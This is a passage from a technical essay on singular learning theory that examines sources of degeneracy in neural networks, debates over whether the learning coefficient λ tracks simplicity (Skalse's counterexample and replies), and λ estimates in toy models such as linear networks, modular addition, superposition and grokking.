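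The third structure is a group of s ReLU units that switch on and off together on every example. The group acts like two linear maps in a row. If the units' incoming weights are linearly independent, the group has s² free directions, of which s are the usual rescalings. Five synchronized units therefore have 25 free directions instead of 5, which lowers λ by a further 10.

This third structure depends heavily on the data. If the inputs fill a region that contains the units' bends, two units can switch together only when their bends coincide, which makes one a rescaled copy of the other. Units that aren't rescaled copies can be synchronized only if the data has a gap, for example between a cluster of inputs that activates both units and a cluster that activates neither. Attention heads have a similar degeneracy if they attend to the same positions on every input. Two synchronized heads of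 size 64 have up to 8,192 free directions beyond their built-in symmetries.

Adding up the counts for the three structures can overstate the total, because the same direction may appear in more than one of them. The counts also depend on the size of the dataset. A thousand input vectors can span at most 1,000 dimensions, so a layer with 4,096 units will look low-dimensional on such a sample even if its activations span all 4,096 dimensions on a larger one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect exact cases to be common in trained networks and don't claim their list is complete.

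A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), tested whether removing the first two kinds of degeneracy makes a network easier to understand. The method re-expresses each layer's activations in new coordinates and drops the coordinates that don't vary or don't affect later layers. The paper compared this method with principal component analysis, which is based only on how much the activations vary.

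In the middle layers of five small transformers trained on modular addition, the principal components included about 14 irrelevant directions, while the new coordinates included 3. In small image classifiers, the method isolated a single direction that distinguished animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did. In GPT2-small, however, the new coordinates were no easier to interpret than principal components. The paper suggests this may be because language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which would violate one of the method's assumptions.

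### Symmetries of the data

Data can have symmetries even when they span every dimension. Suppose the correct output stays the same when we apply a transformation g to the input, such as a rotation. Suppose also that the network can imitate g by moving its weights, so that

f(gx, w) = f(x, g·w)

where g·w stands for the moved weights. If w* fits the target y exactly, then

f(x, g·w*) = f(gx, w*) = y(gx) = y(x).

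The moved weights therefore fit the target too. If g belongs to a continuous family, the solutions can form a curve, so a symmetry of the data becomes a free direction in the weights. Some solutions may be able to imitate a symmetry that others can't, which could give those solutions a lower λ. A Bayesian learner would then prefer them. This could help explain why networks learn internal structure that reflects the structure of their data.

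But the argument works only if imitating the symmetry changes the weights. Consider a tanh unit with two inputs whose target depends only on x1. Shifting x2 by t doesn't change the target, and the unit can imitate the shift by adding w2·t to its bias. But the solution has w2 = 0, so this adds nothing and there is no free direction. The same is true of any tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units if the inputs fill a region. The weight settings that compute the same function are then isolated points, so a continuous symmetry can't change the weights.

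Even when the weights do move, the symmetry may already be built into the architecture. Take a network that computes (u·x)² + (v·x)² for two inputs, with the target x1² + x2². Rotating both weight vectors together leaves the function unchanged, and λ is 3/2 instead of 2. Any two squaring units with equal outgoing weights have this freedom, so the reduction doesn't depend on the target being round. λ is also 3/2 for the target x1² + 4x2², which isn't round.

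Low-rank inputs are the clearest case in which the argument works. If the inputs have no component in some direction, stretching space along that direction changes none of them. A weight matrix can imitate the stretch by changing only weights that don't affect its output on the data. The same is true of models in which the log-probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to normalization. Two settings of the weights give the same distribution only if weighting the features by their difference gives the same sum for every outcome. An imitated symmetry can therefore change the weights only if the features are linearly dependent, up to a constant, which is again the span rule.

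The span rule would also cover the general case if every symmetry of the data led to low-dimensional activations somewhere in the network. Attempts to show that every symmetry does this have failed, and the claim is probably false. Whether a network can imitate a symmetry probably depends on the algorithm it has learned, in which case this kind of degeneracy would count as structural.

### Separating what the data fix from what the network learns

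The span of the raw inputs depends only on the data, so the free directions it creates, like those from a generic symmetry, contain no information about the learned algorithm. Their effect mostly cancels when we compare two solutions on the same data, but not when the data differ. Wang and Murfet note that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum, so two estimates for one language model can differ just because researchers used different texts.

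The input data affects the Hessian before any learning. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reports that, at initialization, the same architecture had very different Hessian eigenvalues for images of handwritten digits than for random patterns.

Training changes the span of the hidden activations, but not the span of the inputs. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) reports that in a network with about 270,000 parameters, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix became evenly spread across scales only during training. The data and the architecture stayed the same, so the change must have come from the weights. This limits what we can conclude from Yang and colleagues' work, because the spread in the data may be necessary but not sufficient for the spread in curvature.

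Training could lower the dimension of the activations by discarding information. The essay *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* considers a network that maps two different inputs to the same activations at some layer. The two inputs have identical gradients for all later weights, which makes linear dependence among the gradients, and therefore a flatter minimum, more likely. If the network discards a distinction because its task doesn't require it, the resulting degeneracy reflects something the network has learned about the data. But units that die by accident can also lower the dimension.

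Low-dimensional activations also don't always lower the λ of the whole network. For example, suppose a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has the target x1 + x2. One solution adds the inputs in the first layer and passes on the sum, so its activations span one dimension. Another passes both inputs on unchanged and adds them in the second layer, so its activations span two. Both solutions have λ = 1, because the six weights affect the output only through its two coefficients, which small changes to the weights can move independently. If only the second layer's weights can vary, λ is 1/2 for the first solution and 1 for the second. Where the addition takes place can therefore change an LLC restricted to one layer without changing the LLC of the whole network.

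## Constructed counterexamples and the replies to them

Several sources of degeneracy act at once in a trained network, but in a model with only a few weights we can calculate λ exactly and check whether it is lowest for the simplest function. The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse uses such a model in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) to argue that a function with a low λ need not be simple. The λ values he gives for his example are wrong, but a different example supports his conclusion.

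### Skalse's polynomial learner

Skalse's model has 15 parameters and computes a polynomial:

f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2θ3x³ + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

He supposes that the only data point is the input 1 with the output 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. The constant is intuitively the best guess, but Skalse holds that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged. A Bayesian learner would then favour the most complicated of the five. (The post originally had the coefficients in the opposite order. Skalse swapped them after a reader objected that the constant was then the most degenerate solution.)

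We can check this with the rules for products and sums. Suppose first that the inputs take at least five different values, so that the data determine all five coefficients. The squared loss then lies between two positive multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. By a lemma in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026), two losses related this way have the same λ and the same multiplicity m. No two coefficients share a weight, so we can add their contributions. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether or not its target value is zero. If the target value is zero, a coefficient made of k weights also adds k − 1 to m at the point where all k weights are zero.

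| Target | Weights in its coefficient | λ | m at the most degenerate solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 5/2 | 11 |
| x³ | 2 | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 3 | 5/2 | 9 |
| x | 4 | 5/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5/2 | 7 |

All five targets have the same λ, and their solution sets have the same dimension, 10. They differ in how many pieces of the solution set cross at its most degenerate point, with 120 for x⁴ and 24 for the constant.

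With Skalse's single data point, even this difference disappears. The loss is (sum of the coefficients − 1)². Since θ1 is itself one of the coefficients, raising it always raises the sum at the same rate, so we can use the sum as a coordinate in place of θ1. The loss is then quadratic in that coordinate and doesn't depend on the other 14, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every solution.

The learner does have the bias that Skalse describes, though. When all the weights are drawn at random between −1 and 1, the coefficient of x⁴, which is a single weight, is smaller than 0.01 in size 1% of the time. The constant term, which is a product of five weights, is that small 51% of the time. This bias appears in the logarithmic factor of the volume law, and so in m instead of λ.

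Skalse's ranking is wrong for the exact λ, but it is roughly what a researcher would get by estimating λ. If the data determine all five coefficients and we measure the slope of log V(ε) at a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁶ instead of in the limit as ε → 0, we get about 1.9 for x⁴ and 2.1 for the constant.

Skalse also questions whether crossings matter in networks whose loss has corners, such as ReLU networks. His example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on both axes. The region where this loss is below ε has about twice the area in a small square around the origin as in an equal square around any other point on the axes. The crossing therefore changes only the constant c, whereas in the smooth loss x²y² it raises m from 1 to 2. But ReLU networks have smooth crossings too. A unit that computes b·max(0, ax) with a target of zero has a loss proportional to a²b² for positive a.

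### An example with the ranking reversed

To support Skalse's conclusion, we need a learner for which a simpler function has a higher λ. Two parameters are enough:

f(x) = a³ + bx

Suppose the inputs take at least two values. If the target is the constant 1, the solution is a = 1, b = 0. Near a = 1, a³ is approximately linear in a, so each parameter adds 1/2 to λ, giving λ = 1. If the target is x, the solution is a = 0, b = 1. The error in the intercept is then a³, and its square, a⁶, adds 1/6. The parameter b still adds 1/2, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3.

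The constant therefore has a higher λ than the line, although most people would call the constant simpler. The cause is the same as in the lookup-table example of Lau and colleagues, where a weight entered the model through its eighth power. A linear recurrent network computes a cube when it multiplies its state by the same weight three times in a row, so cubed weights are less artificial than they may look.

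Writing f(x) = a + b³x instead gives λ = 2/3 for the constant and λ = 1 for the line. Both learners can compute the same functions, the straight lines, but their λ values rank the constant and the line in opposite orders. A smooth change of coordinates preserves λ only if its inverse is also smooth, and the inverse here, the cube root, is not smooth at zero.

### Murfet's reply: the cost of refining a parameter

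Murfet agreed in the comments that such examples exist, but did not accept that they count against the theory. Skalse's idea of simplicity is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Murfet replied that λ is a relative measure of how hard it is to improve a nearly correct parameter within a given model. One can certainly build a model in which this is hard near a simple function and easy near a complicated one.

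We can use the volume law to calculate how many more bits it takes to specify a better parameter. Suppose we know a parameter whose excess loss is below 1/n and want one whose excess loss is below 1/(n + 1). The volume shrinks by a factor of (n/(n + 1))^λ, so specifying the better parameter takes about 1.44λ/n more bits. Summing these bits up to n gives about λ log₂ n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) develops the same idea into a theory of description length. For a regular model with d parameters, a grid with spacing proportional to 1/√n is enough, and the description length of a grid point is (d/2) log n to leading order.

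In the learner a³ + bx, fitting the constant's intercept to within 0.001 requires a to be within about 0.0003 of 1, while fitting the line's intercept equally well allows any a between −0.1 and 0.1. The line therefore requires less precision in a, whether or not we consider it the simpler function.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed to Watanabe's theorem that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data, measured as the divergence between the true and predicted distributions, approaches λ/n, where n is the number of examples. After 1,000 examples, that is about 0.001 for the constant and 0.0007 for the line. Forré was also puzzled by Skalse's complaint that the theory abstracts away from the map from parameters to functions. λ depends on that map, as well as on the data distribution and the prior, and Skalse's example works by making the map complicated.

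I think Skalse's objection and the theory conflict less than they seem to, because each is right about a different question. The theory describes the consequences of a given map from parameters to functions, while Skalse wants to know which maps favor simple functions.

Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all, but doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. Skalse answered that this gap was exactly his criticism. Murfet also granted that some people at a meeting in Berkeley had believed the theory settled the question about neural networks, and that expository writing about it had not done enough to prevent that misunderstanding. At that point, he saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

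Dmitry Vaintrob, another participant in the discussion, compared λ to the rule that light takes a locally fastest path. The rule makes correct predictions although the fastest path need not be the simplest one. Skalse replied that predictions about generalization still need an assumption about the map. That seems right to me only in part

, because the theorem about λ/n holds for any map. The assumption is needed only to say which functions get a low λ.

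### Hoogland's reply: compare λ within one architecture

Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus called the polynomial learner pathological because all its symmetries are generic, meaning they exist for every function the learner computes. Scaling one weight in a product up and another down to compensate leaves the function unchanged. These rescalings have ten dimensions in total, which is why λ is 5/2 instead of 15/2. Hoogland argued that generic symmetries only shift λ by a constant, and that the interesting quantity is how far λ falls below the highest value in the same model class.

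His argument explains why λ is the same for all five monomials, but not why their multiplicities differ. They differ because the rescalings don't change weights that are zero. His argument also doesn't apply to the learner a³ + bx, which has no symmetries because every line comes from exactly one pair of parameters. Subtracting the highest λ in the class gives 0 for the constant and −1/3 for the line, so the line still looks simpler.

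Hoogland is mainly interested in local degeneracies, which exist only at some parameter settings. His favourite example is sliding a hidden bend in a ReLU network. He expects simpler functions to have more local degeneracies, and algorithmic building blocks such as loops and conditional statements to leave geometric traces. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but noted that mathematically it depends entirely on the parameterization. For example, the only degeneracy of the learner a³ + bx is local and belongs to the more complicated function.

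Skalse also called it a "type error" to describe a function as having a low λ, since the same function can have a high λ in another architecture. Hoogland answered that Kolmogorov complexity is relative too, because it depends on a universal machine. Changing the machine, however, shifts every function's complexity by at most a fixed constant. He conjectured that something similar holds for λ, up to a monotonic function. Skalse objected that, as stated, the conjecture is trivially true, because λ has a minimum and a maximum in each model class.

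A stronger version fails for arbitrary parameterizations. Ranking targets by λ gives opposite orders for the learners a³ + bx and a + b³x, so no increasing function can map one learner's values of λ to the other's. The difference in λ can also be arbitrarily large. Suppose two learners each have 2N coefficients, with the parameters behind the first half cubed in one learner and those behind the second half cubed in the other. When the target's nonzero coefficients are exactly those in one half, the two values of λ differ by N/3. Any invariance theorem would therefore have to be restricted to some family of architectures, and nobody has identified that family.

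Even so, Skalse and his critics both expect λ to correlate with Kolmogorov complexity in real networks. Liam Carroll, who wrote an introduction to the theory, suspects a reasonable correlation in practice. Skalse thinks a correlation is almost certain for neural networks, and objects only to the claim that the theory's mathematics establishes it.

### Is local degeneracy more informative?

On AXRP, Murfet agreed that if the "boring" generic symmetries were the only ones, one could treat equivalent parameter settings as a single point and ignore the symmetries. Like Hoogland, he expects the degeneracy that differs between solutions to reflect how each solution models the data.

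Local degeneracy may not always be so informative, partly because a network's position along a flat curve usually reflects only where training started. With the loss (ab − 1)², gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start equal stay equal. This conserved quantity distinguishes weight settings that compute the same function, unlike energy in physics, which distinguishes systems that behave differently. The same is true of position along a flat curve that exists at only one solution. Any information in local degeneracy must therefore lie in which flat directions exist.

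Vaintrob raises a different doubt in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. His example is a network with one input, 128 tanh units, no biases and 256 weights, trained to output zero on Gaussian inputs. The network's output is a sum of polynomial modes, each oscillating more than the last, and the higher modes are extremely weak because tanh is smooth. With n examples, a mode whose mean square is well below 1/n has no noticeable effect on the loss. Vaintrob argues that the number of noticeable modes grows only like (log n)², and the estimates of λ in his sampling experiment grew in the same way.

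He originally took the exact λ to be 64 and concluded that an estimate would reach it only with an astronomical amount of data. In the comments on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, he acknowledged that this value was wrong, as a reader and Watanabe had told him. Kurumadani's counting rule puts λ for 128 units between 5.5 and 6 rather than at 64, because the first eleven odd numbers add up to 121 and the first twelve to 144.

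The correction weakens the example considerably. Each mode adds at most 1/2, so an estimate of 64 needs at least 128 noticeable modes, while the corrected value needs only 12 modes. By Vaintrob's growth law, this reduction in modes divides the required log n by about 3.3. If 128 modes required 10³⁰ examples, 12 would require about 10⁹.

Vaintrob maintains that the basic problem remains. For wide enough tanh networks it does, because λ for the zero function keeps growing with width. Benjamin Gerraty objected that this λ need not grow with width in linear and ReLU networks, and Vaintrob agreed about linear networks.

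The example is still a warning about estimates, because a low estimate in this network partly reflects the smoothness of tanh and the spread of the inputs, neither of which the network learned. However, Vaintrob reports in *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT* that the LLC matches the known complexity of algorithms for modular addition very precisely. He expects singularities to matter in realistic models too, but to become visible only after researchers have accounted for larger and less interesting effects.

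### Testing the three readings

A single dead unit is a counterexample to Reading B, the claim that every degeneracy reflects learned structure. Suppose a ReLU unit starts training with a bias so negative that no input ever activates it. It receives no gradient, so without weight decay its weights never change, and throughout training small changes to them would not affect the loss. Rescaling symmetries are also counterexamples, but a defender of Reading B could follow Murfet and Hoogland and exclude generic degeneracy. The dead unit rules out this weaker version too, because its degeneracy is local and differs between solutions.

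A counterexample to Reading A would have to be a learned structure that leaves no trace in the geometry. The same unit does leave a trace, but no learned structure produces it, so it does not count against Reading A.

Skalse's learner is a more serious problem for Reading A. With the single data point, the loss near every solution is the square of one coordinate, so no quantity that ignores the choice of coordinates can distinguish the solution 1 from the solution x⁴. Measurements tied to particular weights can still distinguish them. If only θ11 may vary, the LLC is 1/2 at the constant solution, where all five weights in the product are 1, and 0 at x⁴, where those weights are all 0. As with Graziani's two networks, Reading A is therefore compatible with this example only if "geometry" includes refined LLCs of this kind.

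λ also falls when a duplicate of a live unit dies between two checkpoints, so Reading C, on which differences in λ track differences in algorithm, holds only under certain conditions. To infer a change of algorithm from a change in λ, we need to know that the idle units, the data and the architecture contributed equally to λ at both checkpoints, or measure their contributions. Subtracting those contributions works only if the parts of the loss that produce them share no weights with the rest.

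An unchanged λ also doesn't show that the algorithm is unchanged, since Skalse's five monomials are different functions with the same λ. Even when a difference in λ comes from the algorithm, the simpler algorithm may not have the lower λ, as the learner a³ + bx shows. Researchers who use λ to rank solutions by simplicity need evidence that simpler solutions have lower λ in the architecture they are studying.

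## Experiments on models whose answer is known

Researchers can most easily check whether simpler solutions have lower λ by using small models for which they know the exact λ, or at least the algorithm that the trained network runs. They can also use these models to work out how much of the degeneracy would exist regardless of what the network learned.

### Two linear layers

A network of two 4 × 4 weight matrices with no activation function or biases has 32 parameters. It computes the product of the two matrices, a linear map from four inputs to four outputs. The target is also a linear map, and its rank is the number of independent combinations of the inputs that it uses. If the inputs span all four dimensions, Aoyagi's exact formula, which Hitchcock and Hoogland restate, gives the lowest λ among all solutions.

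| Rank of the target | Lowest λ | Reduction below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |

Without degeneracy, λ would be 16. The generic symmetry, which inserts an invertible 4 × 4 matrix and its inverse between the layers, has 16 dimensions and lowers λ to 8. The learned rank lowers it by at most 2 more. With ten layers the network has 160 parameters. The symmetry then lowers λ from 80 to 8, and the rank lowers it by at most another 3. (Where the layers aren't invertible, some of the inserted matrices leave the weights unchanged. The split therefore follows Hoogland's suggestion of comparing λ with the highest value in the model class, and isn't a count of orbit directions.)

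A target of rank 3 has the same lowest λ as one of rank 4 and differs only in the multiplicity m. Near a solution where both layers have rank 3, the loss behaves like 15 squares plus a term (uv)². By the rules for sums and products, λ = 15/2 + 1/2 = 8 and m = 2, whereas m = 1 for a target of rank 4.

A trained network needn't be at the most degenerate solution. Let p and q be the ranks of the first and second layers. If the target has rank r, then p + q is at most 4 + r, and at solutions that reach this maximum

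λ = 8 − (4 − p)(4 − q)/2.

The first layer ignores 4 − p input directions, and the second layer can't reach 4 − q output directions. Connecting an ignored input to an unreachable output requires changes in both layers at once, so each such pair removes one squared term from the loss. When p + q is below the maximum, several families of solutions meet, and λ is the lowest of their values.

Suppose the target keeps inputs 1 and 2 and discards inputs 3 and 4. In one solution, the first layer passes on all four inputs and the second discards inputs 3 and 4. The layers have ranks 4 and 2, and λ = 8. In another solution, the first layer discards only input 4 and the second discards only input 3. The layers then both have rank 3, and λ = 7.5. With a million examples, this difference of 0.5 favours the second solution by a factor of about a thousand, although both solutions compute the same function.

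The first solution also has the same λ as a solution to a full-rank target, so λ can't be used to tell that the network has learned something simpler. Training settings can determine which λ a network ends up with. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, so a first layer that stays close to its initial weights will give λ = 8. Weight decay favours layers whose rank is no higher than the target's, and therefore a lower λ.

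Samplers estimate known values of λ well on average, but their errors depend on the solution. Lau and colleagues compared estimates at randomly generated solutions with the lowest λ, which is only a lower bound on the true value at those solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland calculated λ at each solution they tested. Plain SGLD underestimates λ at the most degenerate solutions, and preconditioned samplers overestimate it at less degenerate ones. Both errors tend to exaggerate the difference in λ between the two kinds of solution.

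Non-structural degeneracy is fully controlled in this model because the symmetry is known, the inputs span the space and no activation function can switch a unit off. Biases complicate this only slightly, and Aoyagi extended the theory to linear networks that have them. In the 4 × 4 example, the four output biases add 2 to λ, while the four hidden biases add nothing because the output biases can offset any change in the hidden ones.

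### Exact values for two-parameter models

Linear networks lack some of the degeneracy found in other networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ in a linear network is always half the number of independent directions leading away from the set of solutions, whereas in general this is only an upper bound. A sampler that does well on linear networks might therefore fail on duplicated tanh units, where some directions add 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2.

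*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives exact values of λ for models that include such cases. Its algorithm handles any two-parameter model whose loss behaves like a polynomial. For each term w1^α w2^β in the loss, the algorithm marks the point (α, β) and everything above and to the right of it. It then takes the convex hull of all the marked points. If the diagonal enters this hull at (δ, δ), in simple cases λ = 1/δ. For the loss w1² + w2⁴, the diagonal enters at δ = 4/3, so λ = 3/4, which agrees with the rule for sums.

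The method can give the wrong λ when terms cancel. The loss (w1 − w2)² expands to w1² − 2w1w2 + w2², for which the diagram gives λ = 1. The true value is 1/2, because the loss depends only on the difference between the weights. Using that difference as a coordinate gives the correct value. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs only finitely many steps.

They applied it to small polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and found that λ can fall as layers are added. This can happen even with a single weight. If a unit computes (ax)² and the target is zero, the loss is proportional to a⁴ and λ = 1/4 at a = 0. Applying the unit twice gives a⁶x⁴, so the loss is proportional to a¹² and λ = 1/12. Both networks output zero at a = 0, so the lower λ comes from the architecture and not from anything learned.

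### Modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is prime, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Researchers have largely worked out how small networks do this. The networks place the numbers on circles, so that addition becomes rotation, and they usually learn several circles, each a separate circuit for the task.

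Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated λ for such networks at a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023. They used primes up to 53 and architectures whose parameter counts differed by more than a factor of three, and averaged their estimates over five runs. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on random tables of answers, which it could only memorize.

The estimate grew almost exactly linearly with p for modular addition and, up to p = 25, roughly quadratically for random tables. The networks trained on 80% of each table, so those given random tables memorized 0.8p² entries. The estimate for these networks was close to that number over this range, apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, they memorized 500 entries, while the linear trend for modular addition gives an estimate of about 200. The estimate thus distinguished networks that learned a general rule from networks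 of the same architecture that memorized.

The absolute values agree less well with theory. Panickssery and Vaintrob calculated that a single circuit needs at least 4p effective parameters, but measured about 8p. They suggest that each network may effectively run at least two circuits. The discrepancy may be larger, because their effective number of parameters corresponds to 2λ, while the standard estimator returns λ. If they did not double the estimates, it is a factor of four.

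At p = 53, the networks had learned between four and seven circuits, but their estimates of λ differed by only about 10%. Panickssery and Vaintrob's explanation is that if a few intact circuits are enough for low loss, the near-solutions form several valleys that cross, and λ depends on only one of them, as it does for the loss w1²w2². They acknowledge that this is simplified, because several circuits together achieve a much lower loss than the argument implies.

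Making the network larger raised the estimate only slightly. This is some evidence that spare capacity didn't drive the results, but it doesn't show where the flat directions came from. One reader asked how many came from dead neurons, or from neurons that activate on only a tiny fraction of the examples, but the write-up doesn't give a count. The extra units might have been dead and so added nothing to λ, or they might have been active but constrained very little by the loss. Linear growth with p is compatible with either.

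Counting the idle units would have taken little compute, because at p = 53 there are only 2,809 possible inputs on which to check each unit. The experiment controls for generic symmetries, which are the same for both tasks within one architecture, but without that count it doesn't control for idle units. A memorizing network may need more of its units than one that has learned the rule, so part of the difference between the two tasks could come from the number of units in use.

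The team also estimated λ at checkpoints during training. The estimates used only training data but followed the loss on unseen examples. The checkpoints weren't at minima, so there was no exact λ to compare with. Restricting the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient gave better results.

### Unused features in a toy model of superposition

Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a small model of it that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each input, or feature, has a two-dimensional weight vector that the network uses to encode and decode it. Each output has a bias and a ReLU. Only one feature is nonzero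 in any example.

With 12 weights and 6 biases, λ can be at most 9. Rotating all six vectors together does not change the function, which lowers the maximum to 8.5. At important critical points, where training tends to slow down, the vectors form regular polygons. Chen and colleagues calculated λ exactly at three of these points and also estimated it by sampling.

| Arrangement | Features represented | Sixth output | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ |
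|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 6 | Active | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 ± 0.6 |
| Pentagon, negative sixth bias | 5 | Always zero | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 ± 0.9 |
| Pentagon, positive sixth bias | 5 | Always 1/12 | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 ± 1.3 |

In the pentagon with a negative sixth bias, the sixth output is dead. Its two weights and its bias can all vary a little without changing the loss, so λ is 3/2 lower than for the hexagon. Chen and colleagues used the losses, the λ values and the prior to predict that the Bayesian posterior would shift from this pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. In their experiments, it shifted between 600 and 700. The posterior favors the pentagon at first only because of the unused feature's three free parameters and, to a lesser extent, the prior.

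We could call this degeneracy structural, because the sixth output is dead only as long as the network hasn't learned the sixth feature. The other pentagon represents the same five features, but its sixth output is always 1/12, the average value of the missing feature. Since this output is active, its weights must stay near zero and its bias near 1/12, and λ is 8.5. The two pentagons therefore differ by 1.5 in λ despite representing the same features, and the second pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon, which represents six. This counts against Reading C, on which differences in λ track differences in algorithm, unless we regard outputting zero and outputting the average as different algorithms.

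Dead outputs have an even larger effect when the vectors form a square. As the number of corners with dead outputs rises from zero to four, the estimated λ falls from 5.3 to 3.0, 1.7, 1.0 and 0. Chen and colleagues regard these solutions as less complex because they represent fewer features.

They controlled for non-structural degeneracy by hand, which is practical with 18 parameters. They described the weights by the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, which removes the degeneracy from rotation, and then counted the free parameters of each unused feature. Sampling was more difficult. They tuned the step size for groups of solutions with similar loss and discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. With fixed settings, some estimates were negative because the sampler had moved into a region of lower loss. The estimate of 9.9 for the second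 pentagon is also above 9, the maximum for a model with 18 parameters, but the difference is within the estimate's error.

Gradient descent passed through many of the predicted arrangements but never switched from pentagon to hexagon. Each drop in loss coincided with a rise in the estimate. Of 30 runs started near a square with different random seeds, Chen and colleagues show seven in which a transition occurred.

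A 2026 forum post describes a single-author replication that studied a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00. Only about a quarter of the 20 seeds, all run with the same settings, showed the expected plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. The increase coincided with the late jump in rank, not with the first appearance of features around step 700.

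The author then varied the sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps two features and no transition occurs. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The author concluded that drift in the LLC isn't a reliable sign that a circuit is forming.

This is only modest evidence, because it comes from one author's work on one toy model. The comparison also changes the data, since features are active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. The loss can therefore be about 2.3 times as curved in some directions at 0.3. By the earlier formula for a tethered sampler, weak directions could then contribute up to 2.3 times as much to the estimate, which might explain much of the threefold difference. The post has no count of dead outputs and no exact λ, so the experiment didn't control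 for non-structural degeneracy. Even so, it suggests that a change in the LLC should be compared with a baseline from training in which no circuit forms. The finding about seeds is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on the sampler.

### Grokking in quadratic networks

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to perform well on new examples only much later, and quite suddenly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes that the network first reaches a memorizing solution with high λ and later moves to a generalizing one with lower λ, and tests this on addition modulo p with a network of K squaring units and no biases. Each unit has 2p incoming weights, one for each possible value of each of the two input numbers, and p outgoing weights.

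For the generalizing solution, they derived

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

This formula gives half the number of parameters left after subtracting one per unit for rescaling. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the values in the main experiment, it gives 80,896, compared with 81,408 for a model with no degeneracy. According to this formula, the generalizing solution is hardly degenerate.

The derivation assumes that any change to the quadratic function the network computes will change its output on some example in the data. Modular addition doesn't satisfy this assumption. In each example, exactly one of the first p inputs and exactly one of the last p inputs are 1, and the rest are 0. Adding t to each of a unit's first p incoming weights and subtracting t from each of the other p therefore doesn't change the unit's output. By the span rule, λ should be lower by another 1/2 per unit, which gives at most K(3p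 − 2)/2.

The problem is more serious for wide networks. The task has only 2,809 possible inputs and 53 outputs, so the loss depends on at most 148,877 output values. The formula for K = 1,024 counts 161,792 independent directions, more than the data can distinguish. The network also trained on only 40% of the inputs, so its training loss depends on about 60,000 of these values. Degeneracy from the data must therefore make the exact λ for this task lower than the formula's value.

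The formulas also don't show that the generalizing solution has the lower λ. For the memorizing stage, the paper derives a refined LLC, which treats the incoming weights as frozen and lets only the outgoing weights vary. This λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or between about 2,800 and 27,100 in the main experiment. It can't be compared with a value for the whole network, although doing so would make the memorizing solution look more degenerate than the generalizing one. The evidence that λ falls when the network generalizes therefore has to come from the estimates.

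The final estimates grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. This is a weak test, because the raw parameter count, 3pK, grows in the same way. The slope of the estimates can't distinguish the two explanations either, because changing the sampler's step size and tether moved the estimate for a single trained model by orders of magnitude. The experiments therefore used fixed settings and compared only relative values.

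Growth in proportion to width also contrasts with the hackathon results, where larger networks had only slightly higher estimates on the same task. The quadratic study infers that its wider networks aren't small solutions with redundant units added. Squaring units may partly explain the growth. Unlike a ReLU, a squaring unit can't be relied on to stay at zero on every input when its weights change slightly, so even a disconnected one can add 1/2 to λ for each of the p outputs. The paper suggests replacing K with the number of distinct active units when some are idle, but this may give too low a value because it treats idle units as adding nothing.

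Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimate rose to a peak during training and then fell while accuracy on unseen examples rose sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The total curvature, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, followed a similar course up to this point. Once both accuracies had levelled off, the estimate kept falling until it reached a plateau, but the total curvature began to rise.

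The first decline supports Reading C because it coincides with the network's change from memorizing to generalizing. The later decline is harder to reconcile with that reading, since the estimate changed while the network's accuracy did not. The paper suggests that weight decay continued to simplify the network's internal representation. Weight decay could also have made units idle without changing how the rest of the network solves the task.

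Weak directions could also contribute to the later decline. With this study's sampler settings, a direction adds less than half its proper amount if its curvature, K in the sampling formula, is below about 0.08, so it can largely drop out of the estimate without becoming exactly flat. The study's formula accounts for rescaling, but the study didn't measure idle units or separate out the degeneracy caused by the data. Counting idle units at the peak and at the plateau would show whether they caused the later decline.

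## Observations of trained networks

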